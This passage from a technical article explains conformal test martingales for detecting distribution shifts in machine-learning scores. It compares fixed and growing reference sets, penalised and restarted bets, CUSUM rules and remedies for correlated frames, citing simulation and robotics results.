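The actual false-alarm rate should normally be far below the bound. A linear bet can exploit only the error in the average p-value, and ε at δ = 0.1 is more than four times the typical size of that error. For scores without ties, only about one reference set in 45,000 should have an error too large for the penalty to offset. Liu and colleagues ran the penalised monitor on 1,100 unchanged streams of 4,500 observations, with reference sets of 10 to 5,000 scores, and it raised three false alarms.

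Tied scores are a serious exception. Kuang and Xia tested scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 reference scores and no change. The penalised monitor raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, each only 200 observations long. Because the empirical distribution function counts scores at or below the new one, a 0 gets a p-value of about 0.5 and a 1 gets a p-value of 1. The average is therefore about 0.75, much further from 0.5 than the penalty allows for. Random tie-breaking, as in Vovk's definition of the p-value, brings the average back to about 0.5. An engineer should check for ties before using the method, such as classifier confidence values that the software rounds to 1.

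Removing δ would require a false-alarm probability of at most α for every reference set. Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor meeting this requirement for every possible nominal distribution would detect any change with a probability of at most α. Whatever the reference set, a nominal distribution could exist that produced it by an unlikely accident and otherwise looks almost exactly like the changed data. The monitor would have to keep its alarm probability at or below α on the changed data too, in case that distribution was the true one.

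### Betting on the exact probabilities

Kuang and Xia remove both the penalty and δ by averaging over reference sets. Their monitor bets against the gap probabilities given earlier instead of uniform p-values. In the example with four scores, the probability that the second observation lands in the top gap is 1/3. A monitor that assigns this event probability 1/2 multiplies its wealth by 1.5 if the observation lands there and by 0.75 otherwise, so the expected multiplier is 1. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

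However, new scores also add less evidence over time with a fixed set. As scores accumulate in the top gaps, the formula assigns a higher probability to further scores landing there. For a change at the start, the average gain per unit bet shrinks by the factor $(n+1)/(n+t)$, almost the same as for a growing set. The monitor cannot fully distinguish a change in the data from unusually low reference scores, since either would keep producing high scores.

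More monitoring cannot fully resolve this doubt. If the mean of normally distributed scores rises by half a standard deviation and the monitor has 20 reference scores, no method with a 5 per cent guarantee for all distributions can detect the change with a probability above 72 per cent, even with unlimited time. With 100 reference scores, the limit rises to 99.96 per cent.

### What the tests show about speed

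In their synthetic tests, Shaer and colleagues gave both monitors the same 1,000 normally distributed reference scores. The mean of the new scores then rose immediately, after a delay, or gradually. The penalised monitor detected the change faster in every scenario. Kuang and Xia repeated the tests with 1,000 runs per setting and added their own monitor. The table shows how many observations after the start of the change each method needed to detect it in 80 per cent of runs, with α = 0.05.

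| Change in the mean | Growing set | Fixed set, penalised bet | Fixed set, exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 at the start | 37 | 30 | 24 |
| Rises by 2 at the start | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| Rises by 2 after 600 observations | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| Rises by 2 after 4,000 observations | 167 | 147 | 113 |
| Rises by 0.015 per observation | 76 | 77 | 68 |

Contamination explains little of the difference, because after 19 changed observations less than 2 per cent of the growing set is changed data. The limits on the bets matter more. As Kuang and Xia describe the procedures, the growing-set monitor can multiply its wealth by at most 1.25 per observation, and the penalised monitor by at most 1.43. The growing-set monitor therefore needs at least 14 observations to reach the threshold of 20, and the penalised monitor at least 9. This gap of five is nearly as large as the difference of six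 in the second row. The monitor with exact probabilities can multiply its wealth by up to 1.5 per observation, and it was fastest throughout even though its evidence fades like the growing set's. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about the choice of reference set than the column headings suggest.

Shaer and colleagues also tested images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary photographs. The score was the entropy of a pretrained image classifier's output. The reference scores came from clean images, and each test stream contained up to 37,500 images corrupted at the highest severity. With 500 or 4,000 reference scores, the penalised monitor detected the corruptions sooner than the growing-set monitor, but with 100 it did not. Its advantage was usually larger for blur and weather effects than for digital corruptions, which changed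 the entropy less. With 100 reference scores, the penalised monitor raised no alarm in 9 of 150 runs on digital corruptions, compared with 4 for the growing-set monitor.

Shaer and colleagues conclude that their method needs about 500 reference scores to beat one that uses a growing set. That number depends on the size of the change, on δ and on the limits on the bets, so an engineer should treat it as a starting point for tests on recorded data.

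The penalty delays detection far more when the reference set is much smaller. Kuang and Xia ran a similar test with CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small corrupted images. With 30 reference scores, the penalised monitor needed 3,757 observations to detect 80 per cent of the corruptions, compared with 61 for the growing set and 23 for the exact probabilities. With 20 reference scores, the penalised monitor had not detected 80 per cent after 5,000 observations, while the growing set needed 176 and the exact probabilities 28.

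### When to keep the growing set

A growing set is better when the engineer has only a few dozen or a few hundred nominal scores and wants to use standard software and the bets described earlier. The exact probabilities are a strong alternative for small sets if a linear bet is enough. Both methods also suit applications that need a false-alarm guarantee without the extra δ.

A growing set is better for small changes even when nominal data are plentiful. Suppose a change moves the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.55 and the monitor has 1,000 nominal scores. With the best slope known in advance, the growing set would take about 250 observations to reach a wealth of 20. The penalty would reduce the 0.05 shift to 0.011, so the penalised bet would take about 3,900. Its best η would also be below 0.1, so the rule that cancels small bets would often prevent it from betting.

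A fixed set is preferable when the engineer has thousands of nominal scores and expects a clear change that may come early, or when the evidence must remain visible long after the change. It also needs only constant memory, whereas a growing set must store every new score. With either kind of set, the nominal scores must be independent draws, so 1,000 successive video frames provide far fewer than 1,000 independent reference scores.

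After a long nominal period, contamination hardly matters, because a few hundred changed scores cannot outweigh thousands of nominal ones. Liu and colleagues tested a rise of 1 in the mean after 4,000 nominal observations. The median delay was 227 observations with the growing set and 216 with the penalised bet, whereas both monitors took about 30 observations or fewer when the change came at the start. Liu and colleagues also built a restarting portfolio on the penalised bet, designed to remove most of this slowdown.

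## Shortening the delay when the change comes late

A bet that wins quickly after a change usually loses while nothing is changing. The game is fair, so expected wealth stays at 1, but this average depends on a few very lucky runs, and wealth in a typical run shrinks. When the change comes, the monitor must first recover the lost wealth, which is the main reason alarms are slow after a long nominal period.

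### What a thousand ordinary frames cost

For the power bet with κ = 0.5, the average change in log-wealth per nominal frame is

$$\int_0^1 \log\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}\,dp = -\log 2 + \tfrac12 = -0.193.$$

After 1,000 nominal frames, or 50 seconds at 20 frames a second, log-wealth is about −193, with a standard deviation of 16. Suppose a change then makes every p-value 0.01. Each frame multiplies the wealth by 5, which adds 1.61 to log-wealth. An alarm threshold of 20 corresponds to a log-wealth of 3.0, so log-wealth has to rise by about 196, which takes 122 frames. At 90 km/h, the braking car would travel about 150 metres in that time, and the obstacle is 100 metres away. A bet that began at the change would reach a wealth of 25, above the threshold, after two frames.

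Nobody knows in advance when to begin, but the monitor can divide its initial wealth among all possible starting times. Account $s$ holds its share in cash until frame $s$ and then places the power bet on every frame. The accounts together start with a wealth of 1 and every bet is fair, so the threshold of 20 still limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues use the shares

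$$\pi_s = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)},$$

which add up to 1 and fall roughly as $1/(s \ln^2 s)$. The account that opens at frame 1,001 receives 0.0000145. Five to the ninth power is about 1.95 million, so this account alone holds 28 after nine frames. Accounts that opened shortly before the change also contribute and can bring the alarm forward by a frame.

With a single betting function, the monitor does not have to track the accounts separately. Accounts that are already open all grow by the same factor, so their total $A_t$ follows

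$$A_t = f(p_t)\,(A_{t-1} + \pi_t), \qquad A_0 = 0,$$

and the unopened accounts hold $\ln 2/\ln(t+2)$ in cash.

Two simpler methods limit the loss. The simple mixture includes values of κ close to 1, whose martingales bet very little and so keep most of their wealth. The "sleeper" algorithms, which Vovk proposed in his study of binary data, keep the money in a sleeping account and release a fixed fraction of it to new bets at each step. The table shows how many frames each approach needs to reach a wealth of 20 in the same example, assuming average nominal p-values and leaving out the contribution of accounts opened before the change.

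| Nominal frames before the change | One bet from the first frame | Simple mixture | 0.1% of the sleeping wealth released per frame | Shares falling as 1/(s ln² s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 31 | 7 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,202 | 104 | 13 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 12,003 | 350 | 69 | 13 |

The single bet's delay grows in proportion to the nominal period, while the mixture's delay grows roughly with the square root of that period, because the bets with values of κ that would win quickly have lost their money by the time of the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove an upper bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors, for mixtures that contain enough different bets. A fixed release rate works well for changes within the first few thousand frames, but the sleeping account is almost empty after 100,000. An engineer who knows roughly when a fault is likely can choose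 the rate to match. The slowly falling shares can be used without knowing this. They cannot fall much more slowly, since shares proportional to $1/s$ would add up to infinity.

The power bet with κ = 0.5 is a fairly extreme case. The Simple Jumper keeps part of its wealth in an account that does not bet, and on Hallberg Szabadváry's shuffled wines it lost only about 0.004 in log-wealth per observation. At 20 frames a second, that would still be a loss of about 280 in log-wealth per hour.

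### Where CUSUM helps and where it does not

In 2021, Vovk and colleagues described the loss of wealth as a well-known disadvantage of the wealth rule and proposed CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic as remedies. Both include a bet that starts at the change with a full unit of wealth. In the example above, a CUSUM threshold of 1,728,000 allows an average of at most one false alarm a day. With this threshold, CUSUM detects the change within nine frames, however long the nominal period lasted. However, it limits only the average run length, so it cannot be used this way on a machine that requires a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

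The remedy makes less difference after a short nominal period. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper on 1,000 white wines followed by red ones, using a random forest's prediction errors as scores. The median delay was 70 wines for the wealth rule with a threshold of 100, 68 for CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 and 64 for Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of one million. These thresholds give different guarantees, so the delays can't be used to rank the rules, but they suggest that the nominal period had not yet slowed the wealth rule much.

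Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that both kinds of rule can be much slower. They assume that the observations are independent, with the first $T$ drawn from a distribution $P_0$ and the rest from $P_1$. The monitor is not given $P_0$, $P_1$ or $T$, and it ranks each observation among all those so far.

In their counterexample for the wealth rule, observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before the change and have density proportional to $e^x$ after it. The monitor uses the ideal bet for this change, which multiplies its wealth by $e^{p-1/2}/1.042$ at each p-value $p$. On average, this bet loses 0.041 in log-wealth per nominal observation, and it can never gain more than 0.459 from a single p-value. Even if every p-value after the change were 1, recovery would therefore take about 9 per cent of $T$. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, among runs without an earlier false alarm, the delay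 exceeds any smaller fraction of $T$ with probability approaching 1 as $T$ grows. The real delay is much longer, because at the average gain of 0.041 just after the change, the monitor would need about as many observations as the nominal period contained.

The counterexample for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts places the change at $T = \sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold and thus the guaranteed average run length. The delay is then at least of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, although a delay of order $\log \gamma$ is achievable. The choice of bet helps explain this result. The changed observations gather around the middle of their range, and the monitor uses a linear bet, which cannot profit from such a change no matter when it starts.

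A second version gives a better reason for a new method, because here one of the monitor's bets does win after the change. The monitor mixes two bets in equal parts, a suitable one proportional to $e^{p}$ and an unsuitable one proportional to $e^{-p/2}$. On nominal data the unsuitable bet loses only 0.010 per observation, compared with 0.041 for the suitable one, so it soon holds almost all the money. Each new gambler in the casino copies the current stakes, which are almost entirely on the wrong bet. If the change comes after 10,000 nominal observations, the suitable bet needs about 3,400 more observations to catch up. With a fresh, equal split at the change, the mixture would grow by a factor of γ, here 100 million, in about 470 observations. Both figures ignore the contamination of the growing set, which would increase them.

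### Restarting the whole mixture

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore give every starting time its own fresh mixture. For bets $f_\theta$ with initial shares $\Pi(\theta)$, the mixture that starts at observation $k$ has the wealth

$$M_{k,t} = \sum_\theta \Pi(\theta) \prod_{j=k}^{t} f_\theta(p_j)$$

at observation $t$. The monitor then computes either a weighted sum or a weighted maximum over the starting times,

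$$S_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} w_k M_{k,t}, \qquad Z_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t} w_k M_{k,t},$$

and raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold $b$. Like the newcomers' money in the casino, the weights $w_k$ determine the guarantee. When nothing changes,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{\sum_k w_k}{b}, \qquad \text{average run length} \ge \frac{b}{\max_k w_k}.$$

Weights that sum to 1 and a threshold of $b = 1/\alpha$ give the first guarantee, while unit weights and $b = \gamma$ give the second. An engineer can therefore use the same code for an emergency shutdown and a maintenance flag, changing only the weights and the threshold.

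The weights also largely determine the delay. The mixture that starts at the change begins with weight $w_{T+1}$ and has to grow by a factor of $b/w_{T+1}$. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scores after the change from those before, the best bet gains $D$ in log-wealth per observation, so the delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log b + \log(1/w_{T+1})}{D}.$$

For a bounded false-alarm probability, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the weights $1/\log(e+k-1) - 1/\log(e+k)$, which decrease almost exactly like the shares in the frame example. The delay then grows as $\log T/D$. The delay grows 10 per cent faster with weights proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. With unit weights, the second term disappears and the delay is about $\log\gamma/D$, regardless of $T$.

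These formulas require a bet close to the best one. The full method gets it from the learned ranking described earlier and a fixed, infinite list of increasing betting functions, added one at a time. An engineer can instead restart the bets on a short list, such as the 81 step bets in crepes. Each bet's total follows the recursion for $A_t$, so the monitor updates only 81 numbers per frame. The false-alarm guarantee stays the same, but the delay depends on how well the best bet on the list fits the change.

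### Why no rule can be much faster

A rule with a bounded false-alarm probability must spread a fixed risk over an endless stream, so it can allow very little risk in any short window. Liu and colleagues formalize this argument in a proof that applies even to a monitor that knows the distributions before and after the change.

Suppose the rule may raise a false alarm with a probability of at most 5 per cent, and the change raises the mean of normally distributed scores by one standard deviation, so that $D = 0.5$. We want the rule to detect a change at any time between observations 10,000 and 20,000 within 15 observations, with a probability of 90 per cent. This range contains 666 separate windows of 15 observations. The false-alarm probabilities of all these windows add up to at most 5 per cent, so at least one window has a probability of no more than 0.0075 per cent. If the change comes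 at the start of that window, 15 observations must raise the probability of an alarm there from 0.0075 to 90 per cent. By the data-processing inequality, this takes a total divergence of at least

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{666}{0.05} - \ln 2 \approx 7.9,$$

but 15 observations supply only 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. For at least one change time, every such rule therefore needs 16 observations or more. Later ranges contain more windows, so the requirement grows with the logarithm of the change time.

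Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a sharper version, in which the smallest possible delay divided by $\log T$ approaches at least $1/D$. Their own method reaches this limit, provided that the original score loses no information. It is optimal only in the following sense:

- The two distributions stay fixed while $T$ grows without limit. How large $T$ must be before the formula is accurate depends on the distributions.
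- The comparison covers late changes, for example those in the second half of an ever longer range.
- For rules with a finite average run length, it includes only those whose false-alarm probability by observation $m$ is at most $m/\gamma$. Without this condition, a rule could appear fast by raising many early alarms. The change must also come late compared with $\log\gamma$ but early compared with γ.

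"To first order" means that the result omits terms that grow more slowly than $\log T$, and these can be large in practice. For a rise of one standard deviation after a million observations, $\log T/D$ is 28 observations. The threshold of 20 and the slower-growing term $2\log\log T$ in the weights raise the delay to about 44.

The condition that $T$ grows is unavoidable. If only 50 nominal observations precede the change, the stream differs in just those 50 places from a nominal stream that follows the post-change distribution throughout, however long it continues. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed $T$, a rule with a distribution-free false-alarm limit of α cannot guarantee a detection probability above α for every possible change.

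### How restarting performed in simulations

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated 50 streams of normally distributed observations whose mean rises from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations, and set α = 0.05. Both the ordinary and the restarted monitor used the power bet with κ = 0.15, and the restarted monitor used weights proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. In each stream, the period after the change was five times as long as the nominal period.

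| Nominal observations | Detected by the ordinary monitor | Detected by the restarted monitor | Median delay of the restarted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | more than 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The ordinary monitor never detected the change. This comparison overstates the benefit of restarting, because κ = 0.15 reduces log-wealth by 1.05 per nominal observation, more than five times as much as κ = 0.5. A monitor with a milder bet would have had far less lost wealth to recover.

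Restarting the monitor solves the problem of late changes but not that of early ones. The restarted monitor missed most changes that came after 250 nominal observations and 14 per cent of those that came after 1,000. It still compares each new observation with a growing set of earlier ones, and when the change comes early, observations made after it soon make up much of that set.

In 1,000 nominal streams of 2,000 observations each, the restarted monitor raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of streams and the ordinary monitor in 0.3 per cent, both below the permitted 5 per cent. In a separate simulation with an average run length of 10,000 and a mixture of five power bets, restarting also shortened the delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, and the reduction was larger for later changes. All these simulations used a fixed score, so they do not test the learned ranking on which the optimality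 theorem relies.

### A restarting portfolio for a fixed reference set

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the penalised bet on a fixed reference set. They describe the bet as an investment in three assets. Cash keeps its value. The "up" asset places the largest allowed bet on high p-values, and the "down" asset places the largest allowed bet on low ones, with the penalty applied to both.

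With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies money in the up asset by 1.67 and money in the down asset by 0.19. A portfolio split equally between cash and the up asset grows by a factor of 1.34, the same as the penalised bet with η = 0.5. Every slope η corresponds to such a portfolio, so choosing a bet becomes a standard problem in investment theory.

The solution is Thomas Cover's universal portfolio from 1991. It spreads the money over all constant mixes of the three assets and never moves money between mixes, so the mixes that do well come to hold most of it. After $m$ observations, its log-wealth is at most $\ln(2m+1)$ below that of the best constant mix in hindsight, which is about 4.6 after 50 observations. Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio at every observation and give the one that starts at observation $s$ the share $\pi_s$.

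A portfolio that holds both risky assets incurs the penalty on both, even though the two bets partly cancel. The monitor therefore subtracts the down share from the up share and bets only the difference. Its wealth is then never lower than the portfolio's, and in the simulations the alarm came earlier by a median of three observations. The only settings left are α and δ, and the false-alarm guarantee is the same as for the original penalised monitor.

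That monitor already had two partial remedies for late changes. It sets small slopes to zero and places no bets during a warm-up period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas mention a third approach, a 2022 proposal by Eliades and Papadopoulos to modify the betting function. Setting small slopes to zero did protect the wealth, since the median log-wealth of every monitor in the simulations was between −1 and 0 at the time of the change. According to Liu and colleagues, the remaining delay arose because the online Newton step needed many observations to move the slope away from zero. A newly opened portfolio avoids this delay because no long quiet period has slowed its learning.

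### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues compared the restarting portfolio with the original penalised monitor and a monitor with a growing set. The table gives the median delays, measured in number of observations. The first two tests use simulated normal scores, with 1,000 reference scores for the sudden rise and 2,000 for the gradual one. The third uses the entropy of an image classifier on ImageNet-C, with 1,000 clean reference images.

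| Change | Nominal observations before it | Restarting portfolio | Original penalised monitor | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per observation | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| Corrupted images | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 85 | 78 |
| | 8,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |

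The restarting portfolio's detection delay grew only from 22 to 54 observations as the nominal period before the sudden rise lengthened to 4,000. Most of that increase had occurred by the time the nominal period reached 600 observations, as expected of logarithmic growth. A bettor given the time of the change and the best constant bet needed 11 observations, so lacking that information still adds to the delay.

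The large difference for images that are corrupted from the start is mostly an artefact of the other two monitors' warm-up, a period of about 50 images in which they placed no bets. When the corruption began after 125 clean images, the warm-up was already over, and the original penalised monitor was slightly faster than the portfolio, with a delay of 28 images compared with 33.

Even with restarts, the penalty still delays detection. With only 100 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the portfolio needed a median of 1,065 images to detect digital corruptions, which change the entropy least, while the growing-set monitor needed 384. For faint changes and small reference sets, a growing set with restarted bets is probably the better combination, although neither paper compares the two approaches.

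In one setting, with 4,000 reference images, the growing-set monitor raised false alarms in 10 per cent of runs, although its limit was 5 per cent. This figure comes from a single false alarm and is no evidence against the guarantee. The experiment used ten random orderings of the images, and all 15 types of corruption shared the same clean images within each ordering, so the alarm, at image 392 of one ordering, counted 15 times among 150 runs. Even if the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, at least one of ten orderings would produce a false alarm about 40 per cent of the time. In a separate check with 100 orderings for each of three reference set sizes, the rate was between 1 and 3 per cent.

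### The theoretical delay and the computing cost

Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\Delta} + \ln t_0 + 1\right),$$

apart from a slower $\ln\ln t_0$ term. Here $t_0 \geq 2$ is the number of nominal observations and Δ is how far the change moves the average p-value beyond the confidence band. By contrast, they prove that the expected delay of any constant bet grows at least in proportion to $t_0$, unless the error in the reference set happens to use up the whole band. A smaller constant bet does not help, because it loses more slowly before the change but also wins more slowly afterwards.

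The bound describes how the delay grows but is far too loose to predict its length. For a rise of 1 after 4,000 observations, the bound with its constants included gives a delay of about 15,700 observations, while the measured average was 56. An engineer should instead estimate the delay from simulations or recorded changes.

The portfolio also requires a lot of computation, since a direct calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Liu and colleagues found a faster method based on Fourier transforms, which processed 12,000 observations in 43 seconds instead of 242 on one processor core. But it used 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.8, and they estimate that a computer with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 observations. At 20 frames a second, that is less than 17 minutes of driving. Some frames also trigger longer calculations than others, which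 is a problem for a controller with a fixed deadline. The method is better suited to slow streams, since 20,000 observations last almost two weeks at one score a minute.

A simpler version would suit a car. The engineer could choose about twenty fixed slopes between −1 and 1 and restart the penalised bet for each, using the recursion for $A_t$. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold because each slope gives a valid bet, and the monitor would need to store only one number per slope. The proven performance against the best slope between −1 and 1 would no longer apply, but the drop in performance should be small if the chosen slopes are close together.

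### Changes outside the theory

Both papers prove their delay bounds for a single sudden change to a new, constant distribution. The bounds don't cover gradual changes, though the portfolio handled the simulated ones well. In the test with a slow drift and no nominal period, its delay was 65 observations, compared with 76 for the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. That bet was tuned to the large shifts at the end of the stream and was too aggressive at the beginning.

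Recurring changes are harder to detect. Suppose a loose camera cable disturbs five frames out of every fifty. In the example with the power bet, five p-values of 0.01 add 8.0 to the log-wealth of an open account, but the next 45 ordinary frames subtract 8.7 on average. The evidence from one disturbance is usually gone before the next begins, and after a long drive, five frames are too few for a newly opened account to reach the threshold. A monitor could detect such a fault with a milder bet, which loses less between disturbances, or with a score that summarises a longer stretch of video.

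The proofs also assume that observations are independent. On a real road, one unfamiliar sign that stays in view for half a second may produce nine p-values of 0.01 in a row. A monitor that needs only nine such frames to raise an alarm would then raise one even though the weather had not changed.

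## Handling correlated frames and changing phases of a task

Successive frames resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. The unfamiliar sign that stays in view is one example. Tasks also move through phases with different normal scores, as when a robot arm reaches for a cup, grips it and lifts it. Either pattern invalidates the limit on false alarms, and this is probably the most common reason the guarantee fails on real machines.

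### How repeated frames inflate the wealth

Suppose an ordinary frame has, by chance, a p-value of 0.04. The power bet with κ = 0.5 multiplies wealth by 2.5, which is a fair increase because p-values this low occur only 4 per cent of the time. If the scene then hardly changes for half a second, nine more frames have about the same p-value, and wealth grows by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The monitor has treated the ten frames as separate evidence, although together they contain little more evidence than one.

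In a nominal stream made of independent blocks of ten identical frames, any block with a p-value below about 0.1 multiplies wealth by 100 or more. A new monitor with a threshold of 100 therefore has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in its first half second, although it should have at most a 1 per cent chance over its whole lifetime. Later, losses on ordinary frames happen to give the wealth rule some protection, but CUSUM ignores those losses. With the threshold of 1,728,000, which should limit false alarms to one a day on average, a single block with a p-value below 0.014 is enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm, and such a block arrives about every 35 seconds. Milder bets inflate wealth less but are still unfair. A linear bet with slope 1, placed ten times on the same p-value, multiplies wealth by 7.9 on average instead of 1.

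Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured the effect on real data. They used pretrained models to forecast the next 96 values of series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. A small filter corrected the forecasts, and a conformal monitor with a threshold of 20 tracked the filter's errors. On independent simulated scores, the monitor raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real series, with no faults added, it raised a false alarm in all 135 runs. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions also raised alarms in every run. With a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, where independent p-values would have produced between one and five.

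Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, therefore simulated forecast errors whose distribution never changed. Each forecast covers 96 steps and shares 95 of them with the next, so one odd value affects 96 scores in a row. Scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$. A standard conformal test martingale reached 20 in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, depending on the tie-breaking numbers. When every forecast had fresh errors, it reached 20 in only 2 or 3 runs. A robot monitor that smooths its score over the last 96 frames would create the same overlap.

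### Thinning the stream

The simplest remedy is to bet on only one frame in every $k$. If frames $k$ steps apart are independent, the original guarantee holds exactly. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, scores 96 steps apart share no errors, and only 0.9 per cent of the thinned streams reached 20. This low rate was not due to thinning leaving the monitor fewer bets, which also reduces false alarms, because 73.5 per cent of blocks with the same number of consecutive scores reached 20.

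On the real series, keeping only every 96th score reduced the share from about 65 per cent to about 4 per cent, but this thinning did not restore a guarantee. A live version of the monitor, which ranked scores against a sliding window of 250 earlier ones, still raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 runs.

To choose $k$, an engineer can plot the correlation between nominal scores against the number of steps between them and find where it reaches zero. Checking larger gaps also helps, because the correlation in the hourly electricity data rose again at 168 steps (one week). Scores with zero correlation may still be dependent.

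In most real data, dependence fades gradually and never quite ends, but exact results usually require it to end. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which deals with the related problem of estimating when a change occurred, has a guarantee for data in which observations more than $m$ steps apart are independent, but not for data in which each value carries over a fraction of the one before. Lee and Matni, in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, found that a different conformal method performs almost as well on one long dependent recording as on independent data, provided that the process settles down and the influence of its past gradually fades. This makes thinning reasonable in such cases, but thinning still does not give an exact limit on false alarms.

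Thinning delays detection, so it suits a slowly degrading lens much better than an emergency stop. If correlation lasts two seconds, the braking car's monitor keeps one frame in 40. If a change then makes every p-value 0.01, wealth passes 100 on the third kept frame, four to six seconds after the change, which is too late for the car to stop. Running 40 thinned monitors, one for each possible starting frame, would not help. Each would need a threshold of 4,000 to keep the total false-alarm risk at 1 per cent, and reaching it would take six kept frames instead of three.

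### Betting once per episode

When a machine repeats a task, the monitor can treat each repetition, or episode, as one observation. Only the episodes then have to be exchangeable, and the frames within an episode can depend on each other in any way. Several unusual frames from one episode may be no stronger evidence of a change than a single unusual frame (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022, *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*).

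The monitor takes one random image from each new episode and pairs it with a random image from a held-back set of old ones. A small neural network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. After each guess, the network also trains on the new image, so it can learn to recognise a change it has never seen before.

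Luo and colleagues tested this method in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The network trained on morning and afternoon episodes and then received evening episodes in order as the light faded. The trials without a change used only morning episodes. The table compares the method with two conformal test martingales.

| Monitor | Mean evening episodes before the alarm | Changes missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without a change |
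|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour distance between images | 161.2 | 34 | 2 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour distance between learned features | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of 14.5 is close to the minimum of 13, the number of correct guesses needed to reach 100 with these payments. The alarm came at 5:12 pm on average, and the aircraft's vision system began to fail consistently at about 6:20 pm. In a hardware test, a robot floating over a granite table repeatedly approached a docking target, and the experimenters covered a little more of the target with white strips after each approach. Recency prediction raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot failed at episode 30. Neither conformal monitor raised an alarm before the failure, but this was a single sequence of episodes.

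The proof of the false-alarm guarantee has a gap. It shows that each guess is right with probability one half, but the game is fair only if this also holds given the earlier guesses. If the guesses in a run were either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, each would still be right with probability one half, but wealth would pass 100 in half of all runs. Drawing repeatedly from the same 213 held-back images can create a mild version of this dependence, as a fixed reference set does. The two false alarms in 300 trials suggest that the effect was small. Using each held-back image only once would remove the dependence, but the engineer would need one such image for every future episode.

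An engineer can also reduce each episode to one number and use an ordinary conformal test martingale. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the highest score in each run of a two-armed robot, although it compares that score with a fixed limit instead of betting on it. With 50 earlier episodes, a p-value of 1/51 multiplies the power bet's wealth by 3.6, so an alarm takes about four episodes this extreme.

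A monitor that bets once per episode cannot stop the episode in progress, whichever summary of the episode it uses. It can detect a loosening bolt or fading paint over several days. It can also work quickly for a fleet, since 20 robots that finish an episode at about the same time provide 20 observations.

### Comparing each step with the same step of earlier runs

Changing phases cause false alarms even if neighbouring frames are otherwise independent. Suppose a robot arm's task has 100 steps, and the scores in the 20 gripping steps are always higher than in the rest. Ranked against nominal scores from the whole task, the gripping steps all have p-values below 0.2. The power bet with κ = 0.5 adds an average of 0.61 to log-wealth at each gripping step, so wealth typically grows about 200,000-fold each time the arm grips. The wealth rule may raise no alarm, because the other 80 steps lose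 even more than the gripping steps gain. CUSUM can still raise a false alarm, because it resets instead of accumulating losses, so the losses before gripping don't offset the gain.

The remedy is to rank the score at step $t$ only against the scores at step $t$ in nominal episodes. If whole episodes are exchangeable, each of these p-values is valid on its own. However, the steps must line up across episodes. If an arm grips three steps late, its last three reaching scores are compared with scores from gripping. When timing varies, an engineer can count steps from an event such as the gripper's first contact.

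This removes the effect of phases but not the dependence within an episode. If the lighting is slightly dim, every frame of that episode may score higher than the same step in 96 per cent of nominal episodes. All 100 p-values are then about 0.04, and multiplying the bets repeats the original error. Comparing every step with the same nominal episodes adds further dependence, as any fixed reference set does.

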